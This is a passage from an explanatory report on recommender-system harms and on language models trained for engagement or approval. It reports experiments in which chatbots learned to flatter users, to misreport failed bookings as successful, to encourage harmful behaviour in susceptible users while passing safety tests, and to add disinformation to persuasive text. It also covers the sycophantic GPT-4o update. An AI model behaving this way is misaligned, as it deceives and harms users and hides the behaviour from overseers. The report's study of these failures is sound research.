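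Some newer studies of YouTube measure outcomes that older ones left out, such as changes in people's attitudes. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) surveyed people twice, a year apart, and collected their viewing history in between. It compared 52 participants whose views became more extreme with 286 whose views did not change. The first group watched more videos about gaming, science and technology, and vehicles, while the second watched more comedy, music and films. With only 52 people in the first group and no random assignment, the study cannot show that any kind of video changed anyone's views.

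Recommenders may also change as companies add language models to them. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested using such a model to reorder YouTube's suggestions. They reused recommendations that the paired accounts had collected. They gave the model summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched and of 30 that YouTube suggested next, then had it rank the 30. In one prompt, they asked only for the best match to the person's history. In another, they also asked the model to offer a wider range of topics and views and to rank conspiratorial or extreme political videos lower.

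The table gives the probability that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video for people with right-leaning histories. A value of 0.5 equals chance. YouTube's own order scored 0.48.

| Model | Asked only to personalise | Also asked to diversify and demote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Two of the three language models moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up the list without being told to. They were matching the person's history, which for some people included such videos. A much simpler program that ranked videos by the similarity of their text also moved such videos up. It scored 0.68, worse than any of the three models, and could not follow an instruction to rank the videos differently.

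GPT-5.6 Sol did not promote the videos even without the extra instruction. The researchers could not establish why, though in a separate test the model refused 590 of 600 requests to favour partisan material. Switching models could therefore change what a company's users see, even if the prompt stays the same.

The added instruction is an unusually easy fix, and a company could test it before launch. But the results depend on another model to classify videos as conspiratorial or extreme. Judged by human labels, 38% of the videos it flagged were false alarms, and the human annotators often disagreed with each other.

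With the added instruction, the models' rankings still matched people's recent viewing at least as well as YouTube's order did. YouTube's order was easy to match on this measure because it is based mainly on expected watch time and did no better than chance at putting the most similar videos first. Without live users, the researchers could not measure whether the safer order would have reduced watch time, the kind of loss that led Facebook to limit or reverse some of its fixes.

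## Randomised experiments on live feeds

Random assignment can separate the effect of recommendations from people's own preferences, because the groups start out alike, on average, in their politics, habits and past viewing. The YouTube audits could not fully separate the two.

Many of the results below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people or posts differ from one another. If opinions follow a bell curve, moving a person in the middle by 0.1 standard deviations takes them past about 4% of the population.

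### Angry posts and what users wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the engagement ranking on Twitter (now X) with chronological order (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

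Everyone rated both sets of tweets, so no one was randomly assigned to a feed. The comparison still controls for whom people follow and what they are like, but it measures their reactions to single tweets, not the effect of using a feed for weeks.

The tweets that the engagement ranking selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets (by 0.17).

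To test whether people prefer angry tweets, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Participants slightly preferred the tweets selected by the ranking overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets users wanted.

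Milli and colleagues then reordered the same tweets by what each participant had asked for. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not narrow in this way. The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, and these results suggest that doing so could narrow the range of political content users see.

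### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta let outside academics run experiments on its platforms around the 2020 US election. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the academics chose the questions and had the final say over what they wrote, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They spent much less time on both platforms than users who kept the usual ranking, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. After three months, their political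 knowledge, views on issues and hostility towards the other party had not changed significantly.

Other experiments in the project had similar results. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that removing reshared posts did not change political attitudes, and neither did showing people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. The reshare experiment did find that reshares increase the amount of political news people see. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election, including from the feeds of 25,925 Instagram users, and detected no effect on polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

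Tom Cunningham (2023) complained that much of the discussion treated these results as proof of no effect. In Cunningham's reading, they rule out only effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a person in the middle of a bell curve past about 1% of the population, a small change for three months of a different feed. The results leave open whether small effects add up over years, and whether a different version of the ranking would have had a larger effect.

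### The emergency measures

Facebook's ranking changed during the experiment. Around the election, the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures meant to slow the spread of inflammatory posts and false claims of voter fraud. The public has descriptions of only twelve, from a leaked congressional memo. Jackson (2024) helped to write the memo and summarises it in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*.

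| Target | Change to the ranking or recommendations | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Probable hate speech and incitement | Demotion in proportion to the classifier's confidence | Ended in early December, returned after 6 January |
| Posts with keywords about voter fraud | Demotion, apparently by a similar method | Ended on 30 November, returned after 6 January, ended again that month |
| News publishers with low quality scores | Demotion | Mostly ended after the election and returned briefly in January, but continued for videos |
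| Users who repeatedly posted false content | Demotion | Ended in December, returned temporarily in January |
| Groups less than 21 days old | No recommendations | Continued, as far as the public knows |

Proportional demotion resembles the demotion formula in the theory section. If a classifier estimates a 30% chance that a post is hate speech, Facebook cuts the post's distribution by 30%. A company that acts only when it is nearly certain would not demote the post at all. Internal messages suggest that the measure was very effective. But to reach most of the harmful posts, Facebook had to act on low-confidence estimates, which meant demoting many harmless posts too. Jackson reports that executives hesitated at first and gradually gave way.

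The emergency changes affected Guess and colleagues' comparison group because its members kept Facebook's usual ranking. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of more than a thousand news sources. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until 8 March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that this share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of that gap.

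If the emergency measures had cut the share of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24%, the ordinary ranking would still have shown less of it than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been about half as large. As a rough calculation, suppose that 10% of what people saw in the chronological feed was untrustworthy. The ranked feed would then have had 5.9%, which is 41% less. Without the emergency measures, it would have had about 7.8%, which is 22% less than the chronological feed.

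However, the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently, and the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also can't be sure that the changes caused the whole fall, because several of the known measures had ended by early December and the share stayed low for three more months. Either other measures continued, or something else contributed.

Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results. They pointed out that they had warned against simple readings, and they had written in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat is correct, but it did not tell readers that Facebook had changed the ranking midway. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of such collaborations, notes that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

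Meta told the editor of Science that it had been open about the changes. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, told the editor that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News. The journal then published an editorial to make the caveat more prominent.

The measures also affect how to interpret the results on attitudes. They demoted probable hate speech and claims of a stolen election, so the comparison group probably had a calmer feed than Facebook users had at other times. Replacing this feed with a chronological one did not noticeably change people's politics, but the experiment does not show that Facebook's ranking would have been equally harmless without the measures.

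### Moving hostile posts on X

A chronological feed changes many things at once. In 2020 it showed people fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, and these effects could have cancelled out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead moved only the posts they thought most likely to polarise people.

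The researchers reordered participants' X feeds without the company's permission. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked the political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. The server returned the reordered feed about three seconds later.

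The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, and 1,256 people completed it. It left everyone's feed unaltered for the first three days. For the next seven, one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group, while another saw 23% more than its own comparison group. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

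People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, and the data for the group that saw fewer hostile posts are compatible with anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, adds that nobody knows whether the change lasted. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less sadness and 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while using X, but the final survey showed no lasting effect on emotions.

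The two versions of the paper differ on whether the change reduces engagement, which could cost a platform money. The 2024 version found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog, the version later published in Science found that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they engaged with a slightly higher proportion of what they saw. The loss seems modest, but Facebook has refused or reversed fixes because of losses that its staff described as tradeoffs.

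### Turning X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people stop using a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested switching in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the experiment turned ranking on for some people, turned it off for others, and left the rest with the feed they already had.

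The table shows each change in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
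| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Turning the ranking on moved a combined measure of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. This was four times the smallest effect Cunningham thought the 2020 experiments could have detected. Turning it off had no significant effect on any outcome in the table. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

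The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts than the chronological one. It also had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. After seven weeks, about 24% of the posts in their chronological feeds came from conservative accounts, compared with 15% for people who had never switched. They would still see those accounts if they went back to chronological order.

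Turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 had little effect. Most people in those experiments had used ranked feeds for years, and a chronological feed still showed them accounts that the ranking had helped them find. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result. Subscriptions posed the same problem in the YouTube data.

Another possible explanation for the lopsided result is that people who had already chosen the chronological feed differ from other users in ways that make them react more strongly to a new feed. The result held after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' opinions barely moved. The experiment also covers only X in 2023, under the owners and ranking system it had then.

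If Gauthier and colleagues are right, reactive correction can fail even when no one evades it. A company can remove the ranking that caused a change, and the change can remain because users have since made their own choices that build on it.

### A campaign for sleep that increased late-night use

A recommender can also learn from an attempted fix. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has over 400 million daily users. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded friendly videos, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed.

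For about a week from 29 April 2022, the app gave these videos a higher ranking score for a random tenth of its users between 1 and 5 a.m. It stopped raising the score for a user after showing them one reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

The users eligible for reminders spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than the comparison group, and 2.18% more time overall. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. The increase in total use lasted about six weeks.

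Only 18% of the eligible users received a reminder, as did 2% of the comparison group, so the campaign showed a reminder to an extra 16 people in every 100. If those people account for the whole increase, their late-night use nearly doubled. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short video, so the experiment is worth repeating elsewhere.

Luo and colleagues think the explanation is that the recommender lacked information about some people's tastes. If the software underestimates a person's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows them celebrity videos, so it gets little evidence that the estimate is wrong. The campaign broke this cycle by showing such people a celebrity. When they watched, the software updated its estimate of their tastes and kept using the new estimate after the campaign ended.

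Several findings fit this explanation. The mix of recommended videos changed for at least eight weeks, and categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos generally gained the most. Live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, gained no viewers. Users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. did not change their habits.

But the researchers could not inspect the recommender, and some results fit the explanation less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9%, while the share going to celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%. The explanation also predicts the largest changes for people who had seen a moderate number of celebrity videos before the campaign. The estimates were highest for that group, but too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that the videos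 may have made people fonder of the app in general.

Whatever the mechanism, the campaign's effect was the opposite of its stated purpose, even though nobody was evading it. The app's ordinary software still ranked by engagement, and it used people's responses to a public-health message to predict what would keep them watching. A company that judged the campaign by how many people watched the reminders would have called it a success.

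### What randomising individuals misses

These experiments all compare groups of users who see different feeds on the same platform. They miss publishers' shift towards outrage, the harm that Facebook's staff worried about most, because it affects both groups.

Suppose an angry headline gets a publisher 200 interactions under the current ranking and a calm one gets 100. Under a new ranking, the angry headline would get 80 and the calm one would still get 100.

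| Users with the new ranking | Interactions for the angry headline | Interactions for the calm headline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 |
| 1%, in an experiment | 198.8 | 100 |
| Everyone | 80 | 100 |

During the experiment, the publisher still does far better with anger, so it keeps writing angry headlines, and people in both groups choose from the same ones. The researchers therefore measure only how the new ranking selects among existing posts. If the platform gave the new ranking to everyone, the publisher would have a reason to write different posts. Milli and colleagues make the same point about their own results, since a chronological feed also contains posts that people wrote with the existing ranking in mind.

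Sharing creates a similar problem. In Narayanan's simulation, cutting everyone's chance of sharing a post by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. If an experiment makes that cut for only 1% of users, the average chance falls by 0.2%, and the post spreads almost as before.

People in the two groups can also influence each other. Someone who becomes less hostile after a week of calmer posts may argue less with friends in the comparison group. The Chinese app's software learned from everyone's viewing, so the campaign may also have changed the comparison group's recommendations. Both effects would make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

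Researchers could avoid some of these problems by assigning whole countries or communities to different feeds. But they would then have far fewer groups to compare, and a publisher with an international audience would still write for readers in all of them. Only the platforms can easily run such a test, or keep people on different feeds for years.

### How the experiments fit the internal documents

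Meta has cited the 2020 experiments as evidence that its platforms have less influence on politics than many people assume. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few months of ranked posts make individual users more partisan. They provide little evidence about the complaints in Facebook's internal documents, which were mostly about what the ranking rewarded. If a Polish party makes its posts more negative because the ranking rewards negativity, its followers with a chronological feed get the more negative posts too.

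The experiments also did not test the 2018 ranking that staff had criticised, and neither has any other public experiment. Facebook made its 2020 repairs to the ranking's use of predicted sharing and angry reactions before the study or around the time it began, and the emergency measures followed.

The two kinds of evidence do conflict on misinformation. Staff had found that engagement ranking favoured low-quality posts, yet people with a chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content. Facebook's feed in 2020 combined engagement predictions with quality signals and demotions added over several years, so removing the whole ranking removed those protections too. The emergency measures suggest that Facebook could have reduced untrustworthy content further. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some employees that the company withdrew these measures for the sake of growth.

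## Experiments on language models trained for engagement or approval

Recommender systems can only spread posts that someone has written, but a language model writes the content itself. If a company trains a model to win approval, publishers and creators don't first have to work out what gets attention. Researchers have trained small models this way using simulated audiences. OpenAI saw a related failure in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users.

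### How a model learns from ratings

To build a chatbot, companies typically first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then train it further on examples of good answers. In the next stage, preference training, the model produces responses, people or software score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is a proxy objective, and the adjustment is the same whether a response scored well because it was correct or because it was flattering.

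Many scores come from paid workers who compare two responses. Companies can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from their own users, which cost nothing to collect. A model usually has no information about the paid worker who will judge it, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Training can make the model's responses depend on what they reveal.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

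In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely in nearly all their tests. They used other language models to simulate users and rate its responses, then trained it on those ratings after each round of conversations. They designed four settings in which a bad response could earn a good rating.

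| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket with faulty software | Not mentioning the error | To report a booking that had failed as successful |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | The user's enjoyment after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
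| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only some users, the susceptible ones, reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the others sound advice. The susceptible users' background information hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, but the result did not depend on that particular hint.

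A small calculation shows why training leads to this solution. Suppose 98 of 100 users give +1 for honest advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other two do the reverse.

| Policy | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | −96 |
| Advise everyone honestly | 96 |
| Encourage the two, advise the rest honestly | 100 |

The highest-scoring policy harms two people and raises the total by only about 4%. Someone who checked a few conversations at random would probably see nothing wrong.

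One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

In the same experiments, another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led to a subtler problem. The chatbot stopped reporting failed bookings as successful and instead discouraged people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This resembles creators moving to just below a platform's limit, except that nobody was trying to get round the filter. Training reinforced whatever earned good ratings and passed the filter. In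 the therapy and political settings, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores matched the original's. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger behaviour targeted at these users.

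The researchers reproduced the main result with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model. They had no real users and chose ratings that rewarded harm, so the experiment shows what training can do with such ratings, not how many people would give them. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse, although longer conversations might seem to offer more room for manipulation.

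### Models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on an audience's choices instead of ratings. The models produced sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model produced competing versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different people. They trained the model on the version that most of the 20 preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

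The table gives results for the second method. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged which texts were misleading.

| Task and model | Win rate | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
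| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's best-known result is that, for Qwen's social media posts, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Nobody clicked on or shared the posts, so the 7.5% is the margin above an even split. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in a test set of 1,024 articles. More than 95% of the posts still contained none. Llama started with a much higher rate, and training reduced it by 29%.

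Other headline figures combine results from different models. The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, measured in Llama, with a 22.3% increase in election disinformation, measured in Qwen. The version of Qwen with that increase gained 2.4% in votes.

Some of the "disinformation" may be ordinary error. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. That is false, but it does little to make the post more engaging. The changes to the campaign statements are easier to connect to the audience. The original model called one candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained model described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it.

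The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographics instead of biographies. The 188.6% increase shrank to 77.4%, and election disinformation did not change on average. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased on average with both audiences, so those findings are better supported.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate in the simulation. This suggests that simulated buyers can stand in for real ones in judging which pitch sounds better. But real buyers can also look up a product or return it, so the result does not show that they would keep rewarding false claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented information and so reduce the harm.

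### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. The new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the model gave affirmations praising hunger to someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

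OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores responses with several weighted reward signals, much as a feed's ranking formula combines predicted likes and replies. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

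As with X's reply weight, changing only the weights given to each signal can make a flattering response score higher than a candid one, even if the primary signal favours the candid one as strongly as before. OpenAI has not published its weights, and it called its account of the cause an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

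The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tested the new version on a small share of users, who liked it. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that these users were also more likely to come back daily. A test that measures approval and return visits is poorly suited to catching flattery, because flattery can raise both.

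For the remaining check, experienced staff talked to the model and judged its tone. Some of them told OpenAI that the update felt slightly off. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway because the user tests were positive, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The problem was foreseeable. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, and Williams and colleagues had warned about training on thumbs-up ratings five months earlier. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

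On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions. OpenAI could act faster because it had an older model ready and the flattery was so blatant that ordinary users noticed it within days. They would have been much slower to notice a fault that affected only the most suggestible 2% of users.

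Restoring the older model did not end the problem, because, as The Decoder reports, that version was sycophantic too. OpenAI also changed how it approves releases:

- It added tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- Problems such as deception can now block a release even if user tests look good.
- Staff who test a model by talking to it carry more weight in the decision.
- Some users can volunteer to try a model before its general release.

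These changes address the specific failure in the April release. Catching a new kind of problem still depends on someone noticing it or on an existing test covering it.

### How much flattery comes from ratings

In three open language models, much of the sycophancy came from stages before preference training, including the examples of good answers that developers had chosen. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of these models that their developers had published from each stage of training. Three tests of sycophancy gave nine comparisons, and in every one the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These results count against an explanation that the GPT-4o case might suggest, that sycophancy comes mainly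 from users who enjoy it.

These models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected responses, not from a stream of clicks by a chatbot's own users. The study therefore does not contradict OpenAI's explanation of a sudden change in a model that was already somewhat sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition that fits both cases. Preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the high-scoring responses the model already produces, but not necessarily otherwise.

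How much human ratings favor agreement also depends on the raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. People chose the more agreeable response more often, but the gap was only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate. More worryingly, in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses from different chatbots, the gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims.

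Replacing human raters with software does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with an automated judge that rewarded values such as empathy and supportiveness. That model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge downplayed those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

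Personalisation had a larger effect: across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases. A model that a company finds acceptable in tests without a profile or memory can therefore be more sycophantic in a product that uses them.

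### Flattery in the models of 2026

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether chatbots offer more arguments for the option a person already favours. All 102 models did, including the leading ones of September 2026. This sycophancy had not increased since 2024, but it had not fallen significantly either.

According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026), the rate of sycophantic responses in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. The two findings are compatible, because a model can stop endorsing false claims and still list more reasons for a user's plan than against it.

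Averages can also hide high rates of sycophancy on the subjects where people are most vulnerable. An Anthropic analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Such conversations are common. An internal OpenAI document suggests that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and that nearly half of these concern relationships and other interpersonal problems (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*).

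These rates are hard to compare because small changes to a test can alter the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models respond quite differently when a user poses an idea as a question instead of asserting it. Many tests count how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models have enough space to reason, objections lead them to correct mistakes more often than to give up correct answers. A test that cuts responses short can make the same model look much more sycophantic.

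Sycophantic advice does not necessarily push people further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot that offered 63% more arguments for their initial view than against it. Among those who used the chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. The chatbot also supplied facts and counterarguments, and people may have discounted its flattery.

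This benefit disappeared when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, but the gap was no wider than without a chatbot. The experiment covers single decisions, mostly of the kind economists study, so it provides little evidence about people who spend months discussing a failing marriage or a delusion with a chatbot.

### Are companies tuning chatbots for engagement?

Williams and colleagues cite published accounts of companies retraining chatbots on data from live users. OpenAI has said that it looks at usage patterns when it tests a new version, and the April 2025 decision shows that such results could outweigh staff's doubts. Choosing which model to release based on return visits can have a similar effect to training a model to increase them. A company that tests many versions and keeps releasing the one that brings people back most often is selecting for engagement, even if no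 reward signal measures it. The same kind of selection made Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service better at changing its users.

This pressure may be limited if users don't want much flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. OpenAI's users preferred the flattering update, but they were using it for their own purposes over several days, and it differed from the old version in other ways. Both results could also occur if most people dislike extra flattery but a minority repeatedly return for it.

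Signs of such a minority appear in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of people whose conversations with chatbots had become delusional. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. These are only correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be the ones who prompt such messages. But a company that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations would reward these messages even if they don't cause the longer conversations.

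None of these studies examines a chatbot that earns money from advertising. The nearest evidence is El and Zou's sales task, in which models misdescribed products more often after training. In one pitch, a model said a watch had a silicone case, although the product description did not mention the case's material. El and Zou also found that OpenAI's service for customising its models blocked training on election material, but they met no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

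## The argument from platform history to more capable AI

Platforms have mostly corrected harms after they appeared in use, and OpenAI did the same when it withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT. Some AI safety researchers doubt that this approach will keep working as AI becomes more capable, and the history of platforms seems to support them. Their argument needs six premises:

1. Someone must be able to see the harm.
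2. Someone must be able to trace it to a cause that the operator controls.
3. Removing the cause must reverse the harm, or at least leave it small enough to live with.
4. The operator must be able to fix the problem faster than it spreads.
5. The operator must be willing to pay for the fix.
6. More capable AI makes these conditions harder to meet.

If all six are true, reactive correction will work less well for more capable AI, and developers should rely more on precautions. Reactive correction may still work well enough, because a condition can become harder to meet and still be met.

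We can use platform history to test whether the five conditions matter, but it provides much less evidence that capability weakens them, because hardly anyone has compared corrections to weaker and stronger recommenders. One exception is Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where only the more accurate recommenders learned to exploit how users responded.

### The conditions on real platforms

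Many harms were hard to see from outside, such as the audience that Facebook's recommendations gave to troll farms. Even insiders can lack a way to measure success. A Netflix engineer who commented on Vendrov and Nixon's essay did not know how to tell whether a recommender was serving its users' interests. But even known harms often went unfixed. Meta's staff documented in 2019 that the company's software recommended teenagers to groomers, more than four years before New Mexico sued.

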